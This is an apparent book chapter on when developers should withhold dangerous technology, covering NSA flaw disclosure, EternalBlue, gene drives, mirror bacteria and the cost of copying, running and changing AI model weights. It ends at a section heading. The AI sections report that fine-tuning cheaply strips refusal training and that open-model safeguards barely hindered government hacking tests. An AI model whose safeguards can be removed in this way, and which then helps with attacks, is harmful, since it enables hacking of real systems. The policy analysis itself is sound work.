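The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The percentage is also a poor measure of harm, because a single flaw like the one behind EternalBlue can do more damage than a great many minor flaws that the agency disclosed.

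An agency can also keep a flaw out of the procedure by buying access to a tool without buying the explanation of how it works. In the San Bernardino case, Azimuth sold the FBI the use of its method for unlocking the phone but kept the legal rights to it. Fortune's *We May Never Know Exactly How the FBI Unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone* (2016) reports officials saying that this made the government highly unlikely ever to disclose the method to Apple.

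The strongest reason for keeping a flaw secret is that others may take years to find it. In 2017 researchers at RAND studied a private collection of such flaws and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of them in a year. If that rate is constant, the average wait is about 17 years (1/0.057). A Harvard group put the yearly figure at 15–20%, which implies a wait of five to seven years. At either rate, a secret flaw seems fairly safe from independent discovery, but neither estimate covers theft, and EternalBlue spread because somebody took it.

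Reporting a software flaw to its maker is an unusual kind of renunciation because, once people install the repair, it also takes the weapon away from rivals, including any who found the flaw first. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union could keep its own. A government that reports a flaw loses B but does not leave an enemy alone with the capability. Reporting a flaw is therefore much easier to justify than renouncing a germ, even when others would soon have found the flaw.

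### What a patch can repair

Apple's proposed tool and EternalBlue were both files that anyone with access could easily copy. A stolen copy of Apple's tool would have worked on only one phone, and only for someone holding that phone, while EternalBlue needed nobody's signature and worked remotely on any unpatched computer. Apple therefore refused to create the tool that would have been less dangerous to lose, though it also had much less reason to want its tool than the NSA had to want EternalBlue.

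A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. The attackers keep their copies of the tool, but the tool stops working on patched machines. Suppose the full yearly harm is h and patching halves the number of exposed machines every T years. If harm falls in step, the total over all future years is

h × T / ln 2

With the earlier invented value of h = 4 and a halving time of three months, this comes to 4 × 0.25 / 0.69, or about 1.4 units. Without a patch, nine years of the same harm would come to 36 units. The first figure is so small because Microsoft can copy a repair as easily as a criminal can copy an attack.

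Patching is less smooth in practice. Microsoft's patch was already two months old when WannaCry struck, and nearly all the victims were running a version of Windows that it covered. Organisations put off updates because an update can break something they depend on, and hospitals often have equipment that nobody dares to update. For older, unsupported systems such as Windows XP, Microsoft released a free patch only once the attack was under way. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which helps them attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. And a patch can't protect a device that is out of its owner's hands. If Apple's tool had leaked, Apple could have updated the phones its customers were still using, but not one switched off in a police evidence room.

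Still, no one can send out a patch that quickly removes people's vulnerability to a leaked pathogen. The nearest equivalent is a vaccine, but developers have to design it, test it on people and manufacture it, and someone has to inject each dose. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to reach general use, which was very fast for a vaccine, and they left many people able to catch the disease. A pathogen also keeps reproducing and changing in the meantime, whereas EternalBlue is still the file the Shadow Brokers posted in 2017, and the March 2017 patch still protects computers against it.

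## Gene drives and mirror bacteria: organisms that would copy themselves

The WannaCry worm also copied itself, but registering one web address stopped most of its spread. Living organisms have no equivalent kill switch. If a product reproduces on its own, copying it costs nothing, and its maker can contain it only by preventing every escape for as long as it exists. Somebody still has to decide to use a leaked file, whereas an escaped organism can spread without anyone deciding anything.

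The chance of a leak, p, therefore builds up with every laboratory and every year. Suppose ten laboratories keep such an organism and each has a 0.5% chance of letting it out in any given year (invented figures). Over twenty years, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

Each laboratory could honestly call itself safe, and the organism would still probably get out.

### Gene drives

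Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass one, at random, to each offspring. A gene present in only one copy therefore reaches about half the offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that reaches more than half. Some exist in nature, but in 2013 the biologist Kevin Esvelt realized that biologists could build new ones with CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA. Such a drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome before the animal makes eggs or sperm, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

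Suppose 1% of the mosquitoes in a region carry two copies of a new gene that neither helps nor harms them. Under ordinary inheritance, the new version's share of all copies of that gene stays at about 1%. If the gene is a perfect drive, an offspring escapes it only by getting an ordinary copy from both parents, so a share of q becomes

1 − (1 − q)²

in the next generation. The share rises from 1% to 2%, then 4%, then 8%. It reaches 47% after six generations and over 99% after nine, which for mosquitoes can take less than a year. Real drives copy themselves imperfectly and often weaken their carriers, and mutations can block them, so they spread more slowly and sometimes stop.

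Esvelt began warning people almost immediately. He argued against using gene drives for profit, at least until safeguards existed and the technology had proved effective against malaria (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). In 2014, before anyone had reported building such a drive in an animal, he and his colleagues described the idea publicly and asked for a public debate. In 2016 he asked whether a scientist has the right to try something when a single mistake could affect everyone on Earth.

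Meselson could have kept quiet, but that would probably have delayed CRISPR gene drives by a year or less. In early 2015 two biologists in San Diego, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, reported a working drive in fruit flies, having reached the idea independently. Laboratories that had never heard the warning might also have built drives without precautions.

The 2014 paper suggested using drives against invasive species, which interested conservationists in New Zealand, where the government wants to eradicate rats, stoats and possums. In 2017 Esvelt called that suggestion a mistake, and he and the geneticist Neil Gemmell argued against using self-spreading drives for conservation. His group's models indicated that even a fairly inefficient drive would probably spread far from a small release. A rat drive meant for New Zealand could reach countries where rats are native, by ship or through smuggling.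 Smuggling was a realistic worry because New Zealand farmers had illegally brought in a rabbit virus in 1997 after the government refused to import it.

His group's alternative, the daisy drive, eventually stops spreading. It splits the drive into a chain of elements, each of which makes the next one spread. With three elements, C makes B spread and B makes A spread, but nothing makes C spread. C passes to half the offspring like any other gene, so it never becomes more common than it was at release, and if carrying it is a slight handicap, natural selection removes it. Without C, B declines, and then A does too. In principle, a town could alter its own mosquitoes without deciding for a whole continent. The designers have to prevent the elements from recombining, though, because a version of C that copied itself would let the drive keep spreading.

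This is an unusual form of renunciation. Esvelt kept the technology and gave up only its ability to spread without limit.

### Drives against malaria

People want a gene drive against malaria to spread without limit. The disease kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. Bed nets wear out and mosquitoes become resistant to insecticides, whereas a drive would spread on its own to villages that health workers rarely reach. Esvelt has treated malaria as a possible exception to his rule.

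In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported a gene drive that disrupts a gene female mosquitoes need to develop normally. It wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. Other teams want drives that leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to pass on the malaria parasite.

The benefit, B in the inequality p × h × d > B, is very large here. If a drive would eventually prevent a fifth of malaria deaths (another invented figure), each year of delay would mean about 120,000 more deaths. The possible harm also has limits. A drive can spread only among animals that interbreed, it moves one generation at a time, and a DNA test can detect it. Consent is a harder problem because mosquitoes cross borders. A government that approves a release is also deciding for its neighbours, and it cannot recall the insects if those neighbours object.

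Field plans have gone slowly. Target Malaria, the best-known research project, released genetically modified male mosquitoes without a drive in Burkina Faso in August 2025, as a step towards later work. Within weeks, the government ordered the project to stop. In December 2025, researchers in Tanzania and Britain reported that mosquitoes they had modified in a Tanzanian laboratory suppressed malaria parasites taken from local patients. They had left out part of the drive so that the change could not spread by itself. Nobody had released a self-spreading drive by the end of 2025, and in April 2026 Ornes still described the malaria work as exploratory.

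### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Its parts would fit each other as well as an ordinary bacterium's do, so it could live and reproduce. But they would fit badly with the molecules of all other living things. People would have to build such a cell, because evolution works in small steps and can't reverse everything at once.

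*Confronting risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The article appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included Esvelt and the genome scientists George Church and Craig Venter. According to Think Global Health, the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies.

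Their main worry was infection. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that also have a handedness, and these may not bind to mirror molecules. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who signed the article, told Ornes that he was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Then he considered that the body must notice an invader and cut up its proteins before it can mount much of an antibody response. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting. Ordinary bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep growing.

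Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still find food, since some nutrients have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They acknowledge that their analysis is uncertain, and they do not predict that such infections would occur.

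They also thought that containment would fail. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium that depends on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but it might evolve out of that dependence, and other people could engineer the safeguard away fairly easily or repeat the work without it. So even a careful first maker would have done the hard part for everyone else. Drugs might save some people, but nobody can treat every field and forest. The scientists considered releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria and saw "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm, according to a passage of the technical report that Hanks quotes in The Debrief.

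The 2024 article estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggested that $500 million to $1 billion and a concerted effort, perhaps with help from AI, might shorten that. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Glickstein and colleagues at RAND, still gave a range of ten to thirty years. These estimates are not fully independent, since Relman and one of Glickstein's co-authors both signed the 2024 article.

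### How the builders changed their minds

Some of the signatories had wanted to make these cells. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool. The NSF then awarded $4 million to a group that aimed to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Chinese and European funders supported related work.

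Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, a talk at a Washington workshop, pointed out that a 1992 letter in *Science* had already warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack by normal life. Twenty-seven years later, that warning evidently did not stop anyone from proposing the project. Glass says that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting, and that chemists and cell biologists knew little about each other's progress.

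Esvelt started looking into mirror life around then, with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He had gone public early with gene drives, but this time he began in private, much as Meselson would have. In February 2022 he described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not find a mistake, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. A larger group then spent months trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat.

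Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant, came to believe the danger was real and was embarrassed that she had not raised it first. McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that she and the biochemist Michael Kay gave up their hopes of helping to create mirror life. Glass realised that his two decades of work on synthetic cells might help somebody else make a mirror organism, though he had not been trying to make one himself. He said the argument made him feel ill.

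Researchers rarely argue against work they have grants to do, so these conversions are fairly strong evidence that the concern is sincere. They are weaker evidence that it is correct, because experts who stayed unconvinced had no reason to sign, and nobody could run the decisive experiment without making the organism.

The group briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments before publishing. Publishing still had a drawback of the kind Meselson feared, because it told everyone that a uniquely dangerous organism might be possible. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that Church has said somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could start from work already in print. But the signatories expected well-meaning research to produce mirror life eventually if nobody objected. Secrecy could not have prevented this, because the people who needed the warning were scattered across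 many laboratories and had no idea they were contributing.

### Meetings, funders and proposed bans

In 1975, geneticists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on limits to their own research. At a 2025 conference there, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Further meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, according to Cuéllar and colleagues.

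Funders moved faster than governments. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at mirror organisms. Britain's public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to a list of topics open to misuse. A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, and policy researchers have discussed a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that existing groups of biology funders restrict money for high-risk work and that multilateral bodies turn the norm against it into rules.

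None of this had produced a binding ban by February 2026, when the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland he was disappointed. He thought a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life should be completely uncontroversial.

A month later, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that progress on mirror molecules could make mirror life cheaper to develop, "increasing the range of actors who might attempt" it. Ireland (2026) quotes their brief in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* and adds that no research group is known to be trying to create it. As development gets cheaper, premise 5 of the argument from cheap copying weakens, because one laboratory's restraint achieves less when many others could do the work.

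### The objections, and the mirror ribosome

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has made the fullest case against broad limits. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) agrees that banning dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but objects to proposals to limit basic research because of something far beyond present science. His own group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and no laboratory can yet build even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He compares a moratorium now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, or gene cloning long before it gave people insulin.

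The electricity comparison is poor because a faulty power line doesn't copy itself. The cloning comparison is better but may support the other side. Geneticists paused some of that work in the 1970s until they had safety rules, and the pause didn't prevent bacteria from making human insulin by 1978.

Zhu also doubts that the immune system would be so ineffective against mirror bacteria. Some of the sugars on cell surfaces, called glycans, are less uniform in handedness than proteins or DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger reaction than isolated mirror molecules. Fady agrees that this claim is less settled than the others. His organisation's simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but he wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would detect them. Adamala and colleagues also favour studies with mirror molecules, which would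 not require building a mirror cell.

Other sceptics doubt that mirror bacteria would matter much even if they existed. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, puts them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He thinks they would compete badly with ordinary bacteria, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they add little to the danger of biological weapons, because anyone able to engineer a mirror pathogen could more easily engineer an ordinary one. This argument is persuasive for attackers who want a weapon they can aim, but it doesn't cover accidents or people who want a germ that nothing in nature resists.

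Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously weakened the basic hypothesis, and that no economic gain justifies risking humanity's future. But with stakes that large, almost any unrefuted hypothesis would justify a ban, so his argument needs a way to distinguish the danger of mirror bacteria from the others that Zhu says we would then have to regulate. Unlike most imagined catastrophes, this one has a specific mechanism that many relevant experts examined and could not dismiss.

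Both sides have interests. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and declares competing interests. On the other side, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that grew out of the 2024 group, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop in September 2025 and helped pay for another in Washington days later, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a Geneva debate, notes that governments funded the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have funded much of the alarm. The Fund does not seem to have controlled the National Academies workshop, though. The Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that some participants thought there was too little evidence to assess the threat, and that one considered it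 premature to choose ways of reducing the risk.

Most of the practical disagreement is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce large amounts of mirror proteins, which last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response, so Zhu expects mirror ribosomes to speed up drug discovery drastically. Adamala would stop before anyone builds one because she thinks the path from there to a mirror cell would be fairly short. Zhu thinks the gap is very large. He would consider new rules once someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts, since a mirror version would take longer still. Fady would personally prefer that nobody make mirror ribosomes, but could accept using them to make molecules outside cells if nobody ever put one into a living or synthetic cell.

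Zhu's checkpoint makes sense only if governments can act in the interval, and nobody knows how long that would be. Adam Day of the United Nations University said in Geneva that technologies often get serious regulation only after markets have come to depend on them. If drug companies had already relied on mirror ribosomes for several years when the checkpoint arrived, a ban would be much harder to pass. But forgoing mirror ribosomes now could mean giving up effective medicines to prevent an organism that might be impossible to create. Developers of some genetic AI models have also tried withholding an ingredient instead of the finished product, by leaving virus data out of training.

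### Why this was easier to give up

Few laboratories had the skills to attempt a mirror cell, and many of their leaders helped write the warning. No company was selling mirror cells, and no army had them. Adamala and colleagues argue that the foreseeable benefits are small because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. They could also spend a year debating the evidence with little fear that somebody would build a mirror cell first, because one was at least ten years away.

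Even the fear of a rival (r × L in the earlier inequality) gives a government little reason to build mirror bacteria. Having them would not protect a country from anyone else's, and releasing them would endanger its own people and crops. Nuclear weapons were always different, because a country's own bomb might deter an enemy from using one.

B was close to zero for mirror bacteria, as it was for Nixon and biological weapons, so we learn little from this case about whether scientists would give up something they badly wanted. The malaria researchers badly want their gene drives and have kept working on them. Funders who refuse to pay for mirror bacteria have so far turned down a project that nobody can complete. They will be giving up more if synthetic cells become routine and mirror drugs become profitable. Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror life is completely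 safe because the company will keep the cells contained.

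## What it costs to copy, run and change model weights

The cost of copying a model is much easier to estimate than the cost of copying a mirror cell, which nobody has made. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up a terabyte if each number needs one byte. That is 8 trillion bits, which a line carrying a billion bits a second would transfer in about two hours and thirteen minutes. A portable drive that can hold the weights costs about a hundred dollars.

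The biggest open models are larger than this example, but not by much. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded it and measured its size at 1,561 gigabytes. That is just over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot stores most of the numbers in a compressed format. Downloading it over the same line would take about three and a half hours.

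Making such a model costs far more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI. They put the most expensive training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. An older Epoch AI study found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected it would pass a billion dollars by 2027.

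Even these figures leave out most of the development cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for work such as experiments, generating training data, and training models that OpenAI never released. Spending has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although that figure presumably includes running its models for customers.

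If the maker spends $5 billion and the copyist spends $100 on a drive, the ratio is 50 million to one. At that ratio, Meselson's comparison to hydrogen bombs at a dollar apiece begins to seem reasonable. But the copyist doesn't have a working product until somebody runs the file.

### Running a copy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The computer has to read weights from memory for every token, and ordinary disks are far too slow for this, so the weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to AI chips. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or blocks of weights, for each token. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because different tokens use different experts and all of them have to stay in memory.

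Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 is almost identical to the model in the worked example, with a trillion parameters at one byte each. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives the smallest practical setup as 16 of Nvidia's H200 or H20 data-centre chips. Kimi K3 is larger but can use newer chips with more memory. vLLM is a free program for running models, and its makers' guide, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), gives the easiest setup as eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. The command to start the model is a few lines long.

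SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* puts the cost of a B300 chip at $2.26 an hour for a very large cloud company that owns it. Eight of them therefore cost about $18 an hour, or $158,000 a year, and a renter pays more. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour on 32 older H100 chips, which the official instructions don't list as suitable. The model was ready for use eleven minutes after the software started.

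Hardly anyone can run this model at home, but someone who needs it for five hours can rent the necessary hardware for $320. The need for chips limits who can run a model, somewhat as the need for plutonium limits who can build a bomb, but chips, unlike plutonium, can be rented by the hour.

Serving many users takes more hardware. Northflank, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for this. At Hyperstack's rate of $2 per chip per hour, 64 chips cost $1.1 million a year. The cost per user can still be tiny, because one set of chips can handle many conversations at once. SemiAnalysis estimates a cost of 5 to 30 cents per million tokens (about 750,000 words), depending on the chip and on how fast each user wants the answers.

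The cost of running a model therefore matters more to some holders than to others. A criminal with one task needs a few hundred dollars. A government that wants to run thousands of copies around the clock needs a data centre, and export controls on chips are meant to make that harder to get. But if it already has one, it gains far more from stolen weights than the criminal does.

### What comes with the file and what stays behind

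A model's skill is in its weights, so anyone who copies them gets the skill without learning anything, whereas makers of biological weapons may need tacit knowledge. Running the model requires people who can set up a cluster of chips, but there are plenty of them, and they publish guides.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, costs a small fraction of the original training. People use it for ordinary purposes such as teaching a model legal vocabulary, but it can also remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported undoing the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, with its general abilities intact. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*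 (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" by anyone with the weights.

Other safeguards sit outside the weights and depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor how customers use it, run separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, ban accounts, and withdraw the model. AISI notes that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public.

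People do get around the safeguards on closed models, but when the developer finds out, it can fix the service for everyone at once. A developer of open weights can only post a safer version, which is much less useful because the people misusing the old version would have to choose to install the new one. Microsoft's patch against EternalBlue worked because the potential victims installed it to protect themselves.

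Most of the safeguards now used on open models would not stop a determined person who has the weights. AISI says that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two Chinese open models on hacking tasks. One model sometimes refused, but this did not stop the testers for long. AISI then tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or carry out simulated attacks. Developers may do better by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

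The same permanence is why many people want open weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change the model or take it away.

### Leaks and thefts

Weights spread most simply when the developer posts them. Meta was more cautious with its first Llama models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters. In February 2023 it published a paper and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect.

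Within days, a programmer got the smallest Llama model running on a laptop. A group at Stanford fine-tuned the same model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, producing a passable chatbot for less than $600 in total. Training the largest Llama had taken Meta about a million hours of chip time.

The leak seems to have done little harm, and Meta released the next generation openly that July. It is still fairly strong evidence that p, the chance of a leak, is high, because limiting access to approved researchers kept the weights contained for only a week. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an early Mistral model. In both cases the weights apparently got out through people who had permission to hold them, not through a laboratory break-in.

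A closed frontier model is harder to obtain, since few people outside the company ever hold the file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), defines five security levels by the attackers each can keep out. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 2 ordinary professional criminals, level 3 organised cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 4 the routine operations of capable states. Level 5, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it, could plausibly stop even the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers, who may be years ahead of anything publicly known. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the RAND team counted 38 distinct ways to attack, which include hacking, bribing staff and tampering with hardware.

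Developers don't publish their security level. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4. The companies' plans are consistent with this. According to AI Lab Watch, a website that follows their safety practices, Google DeepMind recommends security between levels 2 and 4 depending on how dangerous a model is, with level 4 only for models that do AI research with essentially no human involvement. AI Lab Watch finds little reason to believe these plans are credible, since they lack detail and are only recommendations. Anthropic says its standard protects it against "most attackers", which does not include the most capable intelligence services.

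This evidence is thin but consistent. In 2026 the leading laboratories could probably stop most criminals from stealing a model, but probably not a major intelligence service that made the theft its top priority.

The size of the weights makes them slightly harder to steal. A model's answers are short texts, so the machines that hold the weights rarely need to send out much data. If a company limits the outgoing connection to 10 million bits a second, copying out the trillion-parameter file takes more than nine days instead of two hours, and somebody may notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such controls. They don't prevent someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out of the building.

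They don't protect the training methods either. In a follow-up report, RAND says these are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation or from a screen someone happens to see. A thief who learns the methods still has to pay for training, so such a leak mostly helps rivals who are already rich.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival acquire some of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers to many questions. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude in this way.

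If the average exchange came to 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives prices that imply about $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate they would cost $520,000, which is little compared with the $141 million MiniMax spent on computing for research and development in a year.

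It is harder to say how much a company gains by learning from the leader. Such a company should need fewer experiments, so it should be able to put a larger share of its computing into final training runs. Consistent with this, Denain and Wu find that MiniMax put about 23% into final runs, compared with 10% for OpenAI. But Z.ai, another Chinese follower, put in only 12%. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if its video models are left out, though Denain and Wu think that figure is too low. They call the evidence inconclusive, and it covers only three companies.

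Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. In the joint British and American tests, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain this weakness. This could happen because closed services block many requests for exploits, leaving few good answers to learn from. If so, a closed model's safeguards also slow its imitators somewhat.

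A developer can ban accounts it catches distilling its model, but it can't rule out distillation while it sells to the public, because customers can use the model's answers as training data. Keeping the model for its own use would prevent this kind of distillation, but the developer would lose most of its revenue.

### How far behind the open models are

AISI's July 2026 study measured the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. It also had them attack simulated networks. One of these attacks, on a company with about 20 machines, had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. For each open model, the researchers then looked for the earlier closed model that had done about as well.

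Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on the networks. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer of them. It also says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap.

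Several other estimates cover general ability. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* relied on outside data. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public benchmarks from private ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score and counts the days back to the first publicly sold closed model that reached it.

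| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model | 3 months |
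| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open model | 6 months |

The difference between public and private benchmark results is the strongest reason to doubt the shorter estimates. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, and those trying to show they have caught up have more reason to do so. The real gap may be closer to eight months than to three.

The gap also changes from week to week. When Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a closed one released 64 days earlier. A month later no better open model had appeared, so by Raschka's method the gap had grown to 93 days. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lead longer.

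Defenders can use the gap to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before attackers have something equally good without safeguards. If the number of vulnerable machines halves every three months, as assumed earlier, 40% would still be exposed after four months and 20% after seven.

But some attackers may already prefer an open model. The joint tests compared Kimi K3 with American closed models whose safeguards the testers had switched off, and ordinary customers don't get those versions. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, reaching step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best closed models got past step 28. Still, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A criminal who can't get past a closed model's filters would find Kimi K3 at least as useful, because the closed model would refuse to help.

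### Waiting for the price to fall

Someone who can neither steal nor distil a model can wait until it is cheaper to train one as capable. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language ability about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $22 million after three years and $3 million after five, even if chips got no cheaper.

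Epoch AI's more recent data show a large drop in the computation needed to train a capable model. GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train and scores 126 on the group's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model from December 2025, took a fifth as many and scores 146. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months after its release, with roughly an eleventh of the training computation, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If the later models were trained on answers from leading models, these comparisons understate the computation they depended on, because they leave out what it took to train the models that wrote the answers.

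The price of using models of similar ability also falls. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, both solved some of AISI's hacking tasks every time. On those tasks, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro at its advertised price. At these prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5.

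### The delay if the leader had not gone first

These estimates measure how far followers trail a leader that has already trained its model, sold access to it, and shown everyone that it works. They are therefore not quite the same as the counterfactual delay, d in the inequality p × h × d > B.

For a company deciding whether to post the weights of a model it already sells, the gap is a fair approximation of how long withholding them would delay open access to that level of ability, perhaps four to seven months. If the benefit is 10, the invented figure used earlier, and a leak is certain because the company would post the file itself, withholding makes sense only if the yearly harm exceeds 17 to 30 units. The earlier example assumed 4. The threshold is high because the delay is short, though the harms from a model that could help to start a pandemic might well be that large.

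The four-month gap can overstate or understate how long a company would delay a capability by deciding not to train a model. If only one company stops, the delay may be far shorter. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same score to the leading models of OpenAI and Google and to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Willison. With three companies that close together, if one cancelled its next model, the world would still have an equivalent within weeks.

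If all three stopped, the followers would have nobody to distil from. They would have to run the failed experiments themselves, without knowing which ideas would work, and persuade investors to pay for a result no one had yet achieved. The delay would surely be longer than four to seven months. Nobody has a good estimate of how much longer, because the followers have never had to do without a leader.

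## Developers that held back a finished or planned model

A developer can delay the developers following it without giving up a model. OpenAI did this in 2019 by withholding the weights of a finished model, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 by restricting who could use one. Later in 2026, both companies postponed some of their training, and Anthropic cited the security of its weights as one reason.

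### GPT-2

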